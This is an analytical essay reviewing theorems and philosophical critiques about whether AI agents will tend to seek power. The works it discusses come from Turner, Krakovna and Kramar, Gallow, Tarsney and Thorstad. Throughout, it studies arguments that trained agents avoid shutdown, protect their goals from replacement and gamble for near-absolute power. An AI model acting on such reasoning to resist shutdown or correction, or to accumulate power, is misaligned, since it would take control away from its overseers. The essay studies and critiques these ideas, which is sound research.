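| Take the best outcome | 100% | 75% | 18 | 6 |
| Take the best with 70% chance, each other with 10% | 70% | 75% | 18 | 6 |
| Pick at random from the top two | 50% | 75% | 12 | 0 |
| Pick an outcome at random | 25% | 75% | 24 | 0 |
| Take the worst outcome | 0% | 75% | 18 | 6 |
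| Pick a door at random, then an outcome behind it | 25% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The two random rules are equally bad at reaching the top-ranked outcome, but only picking an outcome at random favours door B. That rule reaches each outcome with a probability of 1/4, whatever the goal. Picking a door at random treats the doors alike, so it reaches a with a probability of 1/2 and each of the others with a probability of 1/6. Relabelling neutrality requires a and b to swap probabilities when they swap places in the ranking, but under this rule a keeps its 1/2. Turner and Tadepalli compare picking an outcome at random to driving to a random destination, and picking a door at random to turning the steering wheel at random.

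The tendency can even reverse depending on whether a procedure can be redirected among moves or among final outcomes. Suppose a player has five possible first moves and will die unless she picks the one that takes her down a ladder. A procedure that can be redirected among moves will mostly pick one of the other four, and she will die. One that can be redirected among final outcomes will mostly pick the ladder, because nearly all the outcomes are reachable only if she survives. Turner and Tadepalli regard the first kind as less worrying but also less useful, since people usually want to tell a machine what to achieve rather than which move to make.

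### Montezuma's Revenge

All four outcomes in the two-door world are easy to find, but most outcomes are hard to find in Turner and Tadepalli's main example, the 1980s Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The first room contains a key that the player needs to leave. Points are rare, so a learning algorithm gets little guidance.

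They begin with an ideal player who chooses what will be on the screen after 1,000 steps. If every possible screen gets its own reward, most reward functions favour leaving the first room, because far more screens are possible outside it. But nobody sets rewards that way, and no real player could search every possibility. So they turn to rewards that people might use, which give a fixed number of points for each item the player holds at the end, and ask which learning algorithms such rewards could redirect.

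DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm for Atari games, fails this test. Turner and Tadepalli infer from its published score of zero that it never picks up the key. Changing the value of a sword cannot affect an algorithm that never finds one, so DQN stays in the first room under every such reward. But if an algorithm that can explore three more rooms stays because a key is worth more than a sword, swapping the two values will send it out to get the sword. (Turner and Tadepalli also list holding both items as a possible ending. Since both have positive values, a player able to do that would leave in any case.) They expect Go-Explore, a later algorithm designed for games with rare rewards, to be even easier to redirect.

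This is an argument about what training would produce, not an experiment. It assumes that every item has a different positive value and that the algorithm knows how to reach the items it has found. If there are no rewards, they expect a trained player to stay where it is. Their broader suggestion that more impressive algorithms are generally more retargetable is explicitly speculative.

### What competence adds

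A competent planner reaches the outcome it was given. The optimal planner and the one that picks outcomes at random both go through door B in 75 per cent of cases. But if the goal ranks outcome a first, the optimal planner never goes through door B, while the random planner still does so 75 per cent of the time. In this sense the worse planner is more biased towards door B, because it favours that door whatever the goal.

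Competence also makes long plans possible. Suppose door B is locked and its key is hanging by the entrance. The key is worth nothing in itself, while every outcome is worth something. A planner that looks only one step ahead compares outcome a with a worthless key, so it takes door A for all 24 rankings. A planner that looks far enough ahead picks up the key in 18 of them. Here the tendency towards power does come from competence, because a change of goal can redirect a planner only to outcomes it is able to reach. The short-sighted planner lacks relabelling neutrality, since it ends at outcome a whatever its goal is.

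Real resources are often like the key. Money, tools and allies take time to acquire and bring benefits later, which is probably the truth in the common claim. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of an agent rewarded only for the first screen of *Montezuma's Revenge*, which can simply stay there. If the reward is moved to the final screen, the agent needs a long series of correct moves, which most learning algorithms in 2022 could not find. Turner and Tadepalli argued that agents of that time were safe to train because they were similarly incapable of the complicated actions needed to stay switched on against their designers' wishes.

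But incompetence can also strengthen the tendency. A planner that overlooked door A would go through door B for all 24 rankings. Whether the share rises or falls depends on which outcomes the planner misses.

### Goals that fit an agent's training

All of these results count settings, and Thorstad objects that we can learn little about any particular agent from such counts. He points out that agents maximise their own values, not permutations of them. An agent that values being shut down more than anything else will therefore shut down, however many permutations of its values would have favoured staying on. To predict how a trained agent will behave, we need to know which goals its training could have given it.

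Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, narrow the count to the training-compatible goal set, which contains all the reward functions under which the trained agent's action has the highest expected reward in every state it visited during training. Their example is the game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit the training. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

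Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in a new state and let it choose whether to shut down. If it shuts down, it receives the reward for shutdown once. If it instead goes to a recurrent state, one to which it can keep returning, it can collect the reward there many times. When the discounted number of visits to that state is greater than one, swapping the two rewards turns any goal that favours shutdown into one that does not.

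For instance, suppose the discount rate is 0.9 and the agent can reach a resting place on the third step and stay there. Counting from the first step, this gives 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 8.1 discounted visits. If shutdown is worth 10 points, each visit to the resting place is worth 1 and everything else is worth nothing, the agent compares 10 with 8.1 and shuts down. If we swap the values of shutdown and the resting place, it compares 1 with 81 and stays on. With n such recurrent states there are n possible swaps, and leaving ties aside, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in the set lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is at least 90 per cent for nine states.

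Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions behind this result. During training, the agent learns a goal drawn at random from the compatible set. There are finitely many states and actions, no reward is negative, and the agent gives enough weight to the future. The new situation must also be so unfamiliar that the agent cannot reach any state from training.

The proof depends heavily on the agent receiving the shutdown reward only once. If the agent received it at every later step, as it does in the eight-state world, shutdown would count for 10 discounted visits and the resting place for 8.1. An agent with rewards of 10 for shutdown and 9 for the resting place would then choose shutdown both before the swap (100 against 72.9) and after it (90 against 81).

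The argument that the swapped goals stay in the compatible set also has a gap. Krakovna and Kramar correctly reason that changing the rewards of unvisited states does not change the rewards received in training. But an action the agent passed up in training might have led to one of those states, and a higher reward there could make that action the best one. The goal would then no longer be compatible with the agent's training. The problem does not arise if the training states cannot lead to the new ones, as when the coin's new position is in a separate level.

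### Turner's criticism of his own work

The most doubtful assumption is that the goal is chosen at random from the compatible set. Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, attacks a similar step in the argument that AI systems will learn to scheme because more schemers than non-schemers fit the training. He takes a counterexample from *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Researchers trained a neural network to add pairs of four-digit numbers, using 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Nearly all the functions that fit those 992 problems give wrong answers to most of the others, yet networks trained this way do well on new sums, so training evidently does not pick at random from the functions that fit.

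Turner was not writing about Krakovna and Kramar, but his example means that a share of compatible goals, such as 90 per cent, can't be read as a probability without some account of which goals training tends to produce. The example doesn't show that trained agents will accept being shut down.

Turner criticizes his own theorems just as strongly. He calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and cites both of his power-seeking papers. His objection that rewards in training are not goals applies most strongly to the 2021 paper. In reinforcement learning, the reward is a number that controls how strongly each experience changes the system's parameters. A system that has learned from rewards may not be trying to get them, as the CoinRun agent showed when it ran past the coin. Turner and Tadepalli had already conceded in a footnote that they used the term "reward function"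 loosely.

Turner also withdrew his defence of optimal policies as a useful first approximation. A critic had argued that the optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and need infinite computing power, so it would reveal nothing about real systems. Turner later wrote that he had been very wrong to disagree. His complaint extends beyond optimal policies, and *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* holds that any claim of instrumental convergence needs assumptions about the AI's psychology.

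He still thinks the theorems offer interesting insight into systems that plan with an internal utility function. He also thinks the work on retargetability is informative about decision-makers that "care about things", in the sense that they choose according to how many diamonds or paperclips will result. A planner that takes a goal from outside and searches for ways to achieve it is much closer to such systems than a network shaped by rewards is. His 2024 essay leaves aside systems that people deliberately train to be autonomous agents, and the first danger it lists is that people will turn AI models into agents and instruct them to carry out large projects.

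## How much can be predicted about a planner whose goal is unknown?

The theorems of Turner and his colleagues assume rewards for states, a discount rate, and worlds whose parts match. Two philosophers have asked how much of the tendency towards power remains without these assumptions. They suppose that an agent maximises expected utility and that we know almost nothing about what it wants, then work out what probabilities we could assign to its choices. Both write about agents with desires of their own, but their arguments need only a utility function and a set of options, so they also apply to a planner that is about to receive a goal we have not seen.

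### Desires drawn at random

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects to Bostrom's inference from what would be useful to an agent to what it will pursue. A billion dollars might help Gallow reach his ends, but he is unlikely to pursue it, because he values the money less than the time it would take, and he might fail anyway. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible should not stop to develop new technology on the way.

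One could answer that such drawbacks shrink as agents become more capable. Gallow replies that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the drawbacks small has already assumed something about its goal. This reply is good for lost time or a distasteful act, but weaker for the risk of failure, which depends on the agent's ability as well as its desires.

He therefore tests the claim about pursuit. A "world" in his model is a way things could turn out, and an agent's desires give a number to each of finitely many worlds. He treats these numbers as random draws that meet three conditions:

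- the average is the same for every world;
- each number is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as the same distance below it;
- learning how much the agent likes some worlds gives no information about how much it likes the others.

He also assumes, for most of the paper, that each world includes a record of what the agent chose, so two different acts never lead to the same world. He calls this a grand-world decision. This assumption allows the agent to care about how it gets something as well as what it gets. For example, an agent that values calculating the digits of pi might dislike pausing to gather resources.

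Gallow proves that an agent facing a single choice between any two acts with different expected consequences is exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second. If each desire is measured from the shared average, a desire of +3 is as likely as one of −3. So for any set of desires that favours the first act, reversing every sign gives an equally likely set that favours the second.

With three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to be the best, but only within limits. Gallow shows that in a grand-world decision with n acts, each act has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being the best, which is 25 per cent for three acts and 12.5 per cent for four. His result for pairs also implies that no act's probability can exceed 50 per cent, because the best act must beat every other act, and an act beats any particular one only half the time. A forecaster who knows everything about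 a one-off choice among three acts except the agent's goal must therefore give each act a probability between 25 and 50 per cent.

### Three biases

Within those limits, Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. To show this he adds the assumption that all the desires come from the same normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If an act leads to various worlds with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then the spread of its expected utility across possible desires is proportional to

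‖P‖ = √(p₁² + p₂² + …).

If an agent's utilities for different worlds are drawn independently with a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of an act's expected utility is 1 for a certain result, about 0.71 for a coin flip between two worlds and 0.1 for an even lottery over a hundred. A lottery averages the utilities of many worlds, so its expected utility is usually middling. A certain result is more often the best or the worst option available. Since the agent chooses the best option, it is more likely to choose a certain result than a given lottery.

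The effect is modest. If one act has a certain result and two others are coin flips between separate pairs of worlds, the certain act is best for 36.6 per cent of desires and each coin flip for 31.7 per cent. If each coin flip is replaced with a lottery over a hundred worlds, the certain act's share rises to 47.8 per cent, close to its maximum. In Gallow's plotted example, the three acts have probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent of being best.

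The bias towards keeping choices for later can be much larger. Gallow imagines a game in which an agent sees a new prize each day and either takes it, which ends the game, or waits. Suppose there are ten prizes and the agent must take the last one if it gets that far. There are then ten plans, each of whose results is certain, and each is equally likely to be best. Although the agent has only two options on the first day, it waits for 90 per cent of desires, because nine of the ten plans begin by waiting. Door B's share was three-quarters for the same reason.

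Philosophers disagree about how a rational agent handles a series of choices. A "resolute" agent picks a whole plan at the start and sticks to it. A "sophisticated" agent predicts what it will want to do at each later point and works backwards. Gallow finds the bias in both, though for different reasons and not always to the same degree. In the prize game, the sophisticated agent compares the first prize with the best of the other nine, and the first prize is seldom better.

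His remaining bias is towards keeping one's desires, the only item on Bostrom's list that he confirms. In his example, an agent will soon choose between a and b, but it can first change its desires so that it will certainly choose a. If it cares only about which of the two it gets, changing never helps, because an agent that prefers a will get a anyway and one that prefers b will lose by changing. If it can also care about the change itself, some desires favour changing. Changing leads to one world, in which the agent has new desires and gets a, while keeping its desires lets it pick the better of two worlds. When its values for all three worlds come from the same distribution, keeping its desires is better two times out of three.

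The advantage again comes from having more options later. Gallow expects the same advantage in many other decisions about changing one's desires, but not all. For a planner that receives its goal from outside, the equivalent would be a plan that includes a step to prevent anyone from replacing the goal partway through.

### Is it irrational to give up a goal?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to an end) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). Supporters of the convergence thesis rely on means-rationality because they want the thesis to hold whatever an agent's ends are. Southan, Ward and Semler argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

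Suppose a woman plans to run a marathon in October but gives up the goal in June. When she stays at home in October, she is not neglecting anything she is trying to achieve. The obvious objection is that when she decided in June, she still wanted to run and could see that dropping the goal would make running much less likely. Somebody who accepts the argument can reply that she never fails to achieve the goal while she has it.

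The calculation for an expected-utility maximiser is the same whichever side is right about rationality. Gallow's agent compares futures by the desires it has when it chooses, and an optimal planner uses the goal it was given to value every plan, including plans in which that goal later changes. If running the marathon is worth 10 points and a change of heart would cut the chance of running it from 80 to 5 per cent, the planner values keeping its goal at 8 points and changing it at 0.5, other things being equal. It will therefore favour keeping the goal without needing a separate rule against changing it. A planner that counted only what happened before its next instruction would have no such reason to protect its goal.

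The timing argument therefore counts against the claim that every rational agent must guard its goals. It is a much weaker objection to a prediction about planners that look far ahead and judge everything by one fixed goal.

### From a bias to a catastrophe

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested that the default result of creating a superintelligent machine would be an existential catastrophe, meaning one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Gallow thinks the three biases he identifies give this claim at best weak support, because they do not match the behaviour Bostrom feared.

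An agent may find it hard to foresee what it will do after improving its own mind, so self-improvement could leave more to chance. A plan to wipe out humanity would depend on how people fought back, which is also hard to predict. A future without people could contain fewer choices, since other agents tend to force decisions on us. Gallow doesn't claim that these considerations settle which way the biases point, but he thinks anyone who wants to use the biases to argue for catastrophe has to settle it.

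He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone will say either.

In Gallow's most surprising example, the option that leaves an agent more choices also puts its life at risk. The agent can stop for good or play a round of Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. With at most ten rounds there are eleven plans, and ten of them begin by pulling the trigger. A resolute agent equally likely to adopt any of the plans would therefore probably play, although playing all ten rounds would carry about an 84 per cent chance of death. The bias against chance favours stopping, but Gallow still expects an agent with normally distributed desires to be much more likely to play than to stop.

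This result depends on treating each way of dying as a separate world that the agent is as likely to want as any other. This assumption fits most goals people would give a planner poorly. Someone who asks a robot for milk has no preference between its being destroyed in round three and in round four, and wants it to survive because a destroyed robot can't bring milk.

We can also learn little about resources from the even odds for one-off choices, because resources are useful for later choices. In a series of choices, the result depends heavily on whether the goal covers only the final outcome or also the steps taken to reach it. No desires favoured changing its mind when Gallow's agent cared only about getting a or b, but a third of them did once it could care about the change itself.

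### Random goals with fewer assumptions

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) studies agents that care only about final outcomes, with no rewards along the way and no discount rate. They move through a decision tree, in which some branches depend on their choices and others on chance, until they reach one of at least three outcomes. A strategy for the rest of the tree produces a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. An agent's options at any position are therefore the set of lotteries it could still bring about from there.

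Tarsney puts utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, and calls a utility function randomly generated if it comes from a probability distribution with these properties:

- **Symmetric.** Swapping the utilities of different outcomes gives a function that is exactly as probable as the original.
- **Regular.** Every region of possible utility functions with a non-zero volume has some probability, so we can't rule out any kind of goal in advance.
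- **Almost surely non-uniform.** The probability that all outcomes have the same utility is zero, because an agent indifferent between all outcomes has no real goal.

He does not assume that utilities are independent, or that they are as likely to be above average as below it. His distributions can therefore include one where nearly every agent would be happy with most outcomes and another where nearly every agent would be happy with only a few.

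Tarsney then grades instrumental convergence by its strength. Suppose a random agent must choose between two positions, one of which ranks higher on some measure, such as power. The measure is **weakly** convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one. It is **strictly** convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher one, and **absolutely** convergent if it does so with probability 1. An indifferent agent chooses at random. The result must hold for every distribution with the three properties, so even weak convergence is a demanding standard.

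### Four kinds of "more power"

In the simplest case, one position offers more power than another because it offers all the same options and something extra. Suppose a planner faces a one-third chance of each of three outcomes, a, b and c. A tool would let it move 10 percentage points of probability from a to b if it wished. Planners that prefer b to a will take the tool. Those that prefer a to b would never use it, so they flip a coin to decide whether to take it. Ignoring ties between a and b, three-quarters of random planners take the tool.

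Tarsney's general proof has the same two parts. First, no goal can favour the smaller set of lotteries, since the larger set contains all of it. Second, some goals must favour the larger set. The smaller set can be pictured as a solid shape without dents or holes, and the extra lottery as a point outside it. Each direction in this picture corresponds to a utility function, and in at least one direction the point lies further out than any part of the shape. Slightly different utility functions would still favour the extra lottery, so these functions form a region, and regularity gives that region nonzero probability.

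Money might do more than the tool did. Suppose it lets the planner move 10 percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. Every planner that prefers some outcomes to others then gains, because it can move 10 points from its worst outcome to its best. If those are worth 0.2 and 0.9, the gain is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. The old set of lotteries lies in the interior of the new one, with room around it in every direction. The proof that power in this sense is absolutely convergent starts from the planner's best old lottery and, in the same way, moves a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

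Neither relation applies to the two doors, because door B does not lead to a. Tarsney adds versions of both relations that allow relabelling, because door B leads to relabelled copies of everything behind door A.

| X has more power than Y if | Strongest grade of convergence |
|---|---|
| X offers all of Y's lotteries and others too (inclusion) | Strict |
| Y's lotteries lie in the interior of X's (interiority) | Absolute |
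| X offers a relabelled copy of Y's lotteries and others too (permuted inclusion) | Weak |
| A relabelled copy of Y's lotteries lies in the interior of X's (permuted interiority) | Strict |

Permuted inclusion is only weakly convergent because the extra lotteries may be useless to planners that would otherwise choose Y. In Tarsney's example, going up gives outcomes a, b and c probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Going down offers more power because it includes the upper lottery with a and b swapped, plus a second lottery. But planners that prefer a to b go up and those that prefer b to a go down, so the two choices are equally likely. The second lottery benefits only planners that would have gone down without it.

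Random planners are equally likely to prefer Y or a relabelled copy of Y. If X contains that copy and also has options in every direction around it, X offers something slightly better than the copy. This is enough to make some planners that only just prefer Y to the copy choose X instead. Nothing makes an equal number switch from X to Y, so random planners choose X more often.

That still doesn't make the choice certain. Suppose Y gives a 70 per cent chance of *a* and 15 per cent each for *b* and *c*. X starts with a 70 per cent chance of *b* and 15 per cent each for *a* and *c*, and lets the planner move 10 percentage points of probability between any two outcomes. A planner that cares only about *a* has a 70 per cent chance of getting it in Y and at most 25 per cent in X, so it chooses Y.

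Tarsney uses the first two relations to support some familiar examples of convergence. A destroyed agent can bring about only one lottery. If it could get the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival offers at least as much power as destruction, and usually more. Free information can't reduce an agent's options, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. This is close to I. J. Good's 1966 theorem that free information never has negative value for an expected-utility maximiser. Tarsney admits that the support is weaker for money and other all-purpose resources, because few resources help with literally every goal.

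Gallow objects to a similar definition of power, as the ability to pursue one's ends without incurring costs, because it makes power valuable by definition. Cost-free birthday candles, he says, are instrumentally valuable in the same sense. Tarsney answers that his results are simple but not tautologies, and that they bear on how much an agent would risk to gain power. If a planner's present position is worth 0.6 to it and one with more options is worth 0.8, it will accept up to a 25 per cent risk of an outcome worth nothing to reach the better position. He accepts that real choices seldom satisfy the strict relations his results assume, since most actions close off some possibilities while opening others.

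### Why no complete ranking works

Tarsney proves in his Proposition 5 that no complete ranking of positions can be even weakly convergent, using two positions that suit different kinds of agent. This includes any ranking based on a single number that measures the power of each position.

In an example with four possible outcomes, a planner in one position can delete an outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. A planner in the other position can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each. An easily pleased planner assigns a utility of 0 to one outcome and 1 to the other three, while a hard-to-please planner assigns 1 to one outcome and 0 to the other three.

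| Planner | Best result from deleting | Best result from boosting |
|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased (1, 1, 1, 0) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easily pleased planner deletes the one outcome it dislikes and is certain to be satisfied. If it boosts an outcome instead, it still faces a 1/6 chance of the bad one. The hard-to-please planner does better by boosting the only outcome it wants. Both results hold however these values are assigned to the four outcomes, so symmetry doesn't help in choosing between the positions.

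A regular distribution can't contain only easily pleased planners, but it can concentrate as much probability as we like on goals very close to theirs. Planners drawn from such a distribution almost always choose to delete. If we instead concentrate the probability around the hard-to-please goals, they almost always choose to boost. A complete ranking must place one position above the other or rank them equally, and in every case at least one of these distributions contradicts it.

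For four outcomes there is a simple test. Put the utilities in order from highest to lowest, u₁ to u₄. Deleting is better exactly when

u₂ + u₃ > u₁ + u₄.

A planner with utilities of 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0 should therefore delete, and one with 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0 should boost. Both rank the outcomes in the same order, so even knowing a planner's full ranking would not always be enough to predict its choice.

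Averaging doesn't solve the problem. Tarsney considers measuring power by finding the highest probability that the agent could give to each set of outcomes, then averaging these probabilities over all the sets. With four outcomes there are 16 sets, counting the empty one, and both positions score 31/48, or about 0.65, even though one kind of planner nearly always takes the first position and another kind nearly always takes the second.

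This difficulty would not appear under Gallow's assumptions. If the four utilities are independent and each is as likely to lie above a common average as the same distance below it, exactly half of planners delete and half boost. This is because reflecting every utility about the average turns a goal that favours deleting into an equally likely goal that favours boosting. But the even split depends on the assumption about how goals vary, and not knowing a planner's goal doesn't by itself justify that assumption. Tarsney concludes that a definition of power that ignores where an agent's goals came from will either leave some positions unranked or fail to predict which of them agents choose.

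### When power is nearly absolute

Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. A planner with this ability could also produce any lottery over outcomes by randomising, so its options include both deleting and boosting. It faces no trade-off between kinds of power, and no planner can do better, whatever its goal.

Such perfect control is unlikely and perhaps impossible, but something close to it is almost as attractive. If a planner's utilities run from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best, and it can bring about any outcome it chooses with 99 per cent probability, its expected utility is at least 0.99. Ignoring what it would have to give up to gain this power, only a planner that already expects more than 0.99 could have reason to decline it.

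Whether a planner seeks power depends a good deal on what it must give up, however, and how much it will give up depends on its goal. Suppose a planner in the boosting position can gamble on getting absolute power, but will end up with its worst outcome if it fails. The easily pleased planner expects 5/6 without gambling, so it needs a chance of success above 5/6, or about 83 per cent. The hard-to-please planner expects 1/2, so it will gamble at anything above 50 per cent. In the deleting position, the easily pleased planner has no reason to gamble because it is certain of a perfect result.

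Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence will predict more about future AI agents if they have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It may predict little about agents in a world like the present one, where many powerful parties hold each other in check and seeking power is risky. He leaves open when one agent's gain in power must be another's loss.

The possible stakes also affect how we should take Gallow's warning about "more likely" and "likely". Tarsney remarks that a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. But that figure would need support, and he gives no argument that the goals of real agents will resemble random draws. He says they could predictably turn out to be benign or averse to seeking power.

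### Useful, pursued, and pursued to catastrophe

Thorstad calls the two parts of Bostrom's thesis "Goal Realization", the claim about what is useful, and "Goal Pursuit", the claim about what agents are likely to seek. He adds a third, stronger claim, "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue these things to the point where success would permanently disempower humanity.

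Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people seek some money, fewer would take it if doing so greatly harmed others, and very few try to rule the world, partly, he thinks, because most would not enjoy ruling it. An argument that an agent will seek some money is therefore far from enough to show that it will try to rule the world.

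Even the first claim requires care about what it means to make a goal more likely to be achieved. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what "promoting" a goal is, and examines whether existing accounts can support the argument's alarming conclusions.

The bank example works because a person has many goals, whereas a planner has only the goal it was given. If that goal is simply to make as much money as possible, fairness doesn't matter to the plan unless unfairness gets in the way, and the plan may well include robbing the bank. Such a planner would pursue more of the actions that are useful for its goal than a person would, but not all of them, since robbery, for example, takes time and might fail. It would reject more of them if its goal also gave weight to honesty and the law.

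We can therefore predict fairly little that holds for every goal. Gaining options without giving anything up never makes an optimal planner worse off by the standard of its goal, and being able to move in every direction makes it better off unless it is indifferent to everything. Near-absolute power comes close to giving it that ability. The majorities for door B, for waiting and for keeping one's desires only give odds across many goals, under an assumption about how the goals are distributed, so any single goal can be an exception.

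To predict which of two different kinds of power a planner will choose, or what it will give up to gain power, we need to know how strongly its goal favours some outcomes over others. The catastrophic claim requires still more information. Thorstad describes two kinds of goal that could support it: one that gives far too little weight to people losing control, and one that gives this some weight but also values something that can grow enough to outweigh it. For example, a goal might award one point for each paperclip and deduct a million points for disempowering humanity. An optimal planner with this goal would disempower humanity to make ten million more paperclips, but not to make half a million more.

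## Does "most goals" depend on how outcomes are counted?

Most rankings favour door B because we counted three outcomes behind it and only one, outcome a, behind door A. The result therefore depends on what counts as one outcome. Suppose outcome a is a cup of tea, and the planner can serve it in any of nine cups, one for each combination of three colours and three sizes. We ignored the cups when we counted four outcomes. If we record the colour, there are six outcomes, three behind each door. Each comes first in 120 of the 720 possible rankings, so the optimal planner takes each door for 360 rankings. If we also record the size, nine of the twelve outcomes are behind door A, and the planner takes that door for 75 per cent of rankings.

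Only the set of goals we count has changed. The world is the same, and so is the planner's choice for any particular goal. For example, someone who likes tea best and doesn't care about the cup gets tea through door A under every description.

A finer description also changes the orbits, so it doesn't help that the theorems hold in every orbit. A goal that gives 10 points to tea, 6 to b, 3 to c and 1 to d has 24 relabellings, of which 18 favour door B. Once we record the colour, the same goal gives 10 points to each of three outcomes. Of the 120 ways to arrange its values over the six outcomes, six favour door A and six favour door B. The other 108 put at least one 10 behind each door, which leaves the planner indifferent.

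Relabelling neutrality also depends on how the outcomes are described. A planner that has it cannot treat the doors evenly if there are four outcomes, but must treat them evenly on average if there are six.

### What the planner can control

Recording the colour made door A the best choice for more goals because the planner could choose the colour. If a machine picks the colour at random, the planner has only one option behind door A, a lottery over three outcomes. With independent uniform utilities, this lottery beats the best of b, c and d for only one goal in six, compared with one in four when we ignored the colour. The share falls because an average of three values is less likely to be very high than a single value.

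The results about shutdown depend less on how outcomes are counted. A robot controls nothing that happens in the world after it switches off, so shutdown remains a single option however finely we describe those events.

Turner discusses the problem of splitting in *MDPs are not subjective* (originally titled *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*). One state in the model might really be a million states that look similar to us, and optimal policies would then tend to go there. The post quotes a critic who wrote that POWER "depends on arbitrary choices" in how one designs the model. Turner once agreed, but now thinks this is wrong because the agent's design and the workings of its task determine the model.

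That is a good answer for a planner with a fixed input format. If it accepts only rankings of a, b, c and d, nobody can ask it for a red cup, and 18 of the 24 goals it accepts send it through door B. But another planner with the same skill in the same world might accept rankings of all twelve outcomes, and most of those goals would send it through door A. Each planner's format determines how its goals are counted, but neither count is neutral. A planner that takes requests in ordinary English has no fixed list of outcomes.

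### Dreamland

Thorstad uses a similar idea to challenge the theorems. He takes Turner and colleagues' world of two rooms and an off switch, and replaces shutdown with Dreamland, a network of states that each stand for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. The agent can go from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step, but it can never leave.

If the agent can also stay where it is, a Dreamland with three states already contains a copy of everything it can do in either room. By the theorem about actions, most goals therefore favour Dreamland over either room at every discount rate. The majority grows with the number of states. If Dreamland has 96 states, then in 96 per cent of the relabellings of any goal without ties, the highest value among those states and the four corners of the two rooms is in Dreamland. In those cases, a planner that maximises average reward will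 go there and stay.

Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two unattractive answers. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then the danger is easy to remedy, since we could teach agents about Dreamland and leave them there. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar the states are and value them all about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer, but he thinks it requires giving up the way of counting outcomes that made shutdown look unattractive.

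The remedy would not work on most planners that people would want to use. A planner whose goal is to make paperclips gets none by counting sheep, so it has no reason to enter Dreamland, however large it is. Adding states to Dreamland only adds many goals about sheep to the count. The theorem is still true of the larger set of goals, but it gives no reason to expect a planner with an ordinary goal to go to Dreamland. This leaves the second answer and the problem of deciding which goals to count.

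### Similar states and simple goals

One could count only goals that give similar states similar values. Suppose the value of each Dreamland state is a shared amount, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, plus a separate bonus of at most 0.01. In the original world, shutdown was best for about 23.5 per cent of goals under average reward. Dreamland is then best for at most 24.5 per cent, even if it has a million states, because those states differ so little in value.

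This deals with the sheep, but someone still has to decide which states are similar. If b, c and d are three kinds of coffee and we count only goals that rank tea against coffee, half of those goals favour each door. The restriction can also interfere with the proofs, which swap the values of individual states. If a goal treats all the sheep states alike, swapping the value of one of them with that of a corner of a room can produce a goal that doesn't, and that new goal falls outside the restricted set.

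We could also give simpler goals more weight. A standard way halves a goal's weight for every extra bit in the shortest program that describes it. A reader of Turner's post *Seeking Power is Convergently Instrumental in a Broad Class of Environments* asked whether the results would still hold under this weighting. Another commenter thought they roughly would, because each goal that doesn't favour power has many relabelled partners that do, and each partner is only slightly more complicated than the original.

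The reader then pointed out a mistake. If there are N partners, it takes about log₂ N bits to specify one of them, which divides its weight by about N. Together, the N partners therefore weigh no more than the single goal they came from. In the two-door world, if each of the three partners takes 2 extra bits to specify, their combined weight is 3/4, compared with 1 for the goal that favours door A. The program that finds the partners must also contain a description of the environment, which could easily take more than 100 bits and so divide their weight by more than 2¹⁰⁰. The other commenter withdrew the claim. Goals that favour power might still have most of the weight, but this proof doesn't show it.

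Simplicity weights make splitting less of a problem. Picking out one state among 1,024 takes about 10 bits, so 1,024 goals that each favour a different sheep have about as much combined weight as one goal that doesn't need to specify a sheep. Enlarging Dreamland therefore adds little weight. But the same arithmetic applies to the many outcomes that an agent can reach by staying switched on, so goals that favour survival are no longer guaranteed a majority of the weight. Which goals are simple also depends partly on the programming language, so we still have to choose a standard.

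### Could the values easily have been different?

Even if everyone agreed on a list of outcomes, it would not be obvious why the relabelled goals matter. On Thorstad's most charitable reading, an agent that values shutdown is lucky, because slightly different training could have given it some relabelling of those values, and most relabellings favour staying on. If we trained many such agents, we should then expect many of them to avoid shutdown.

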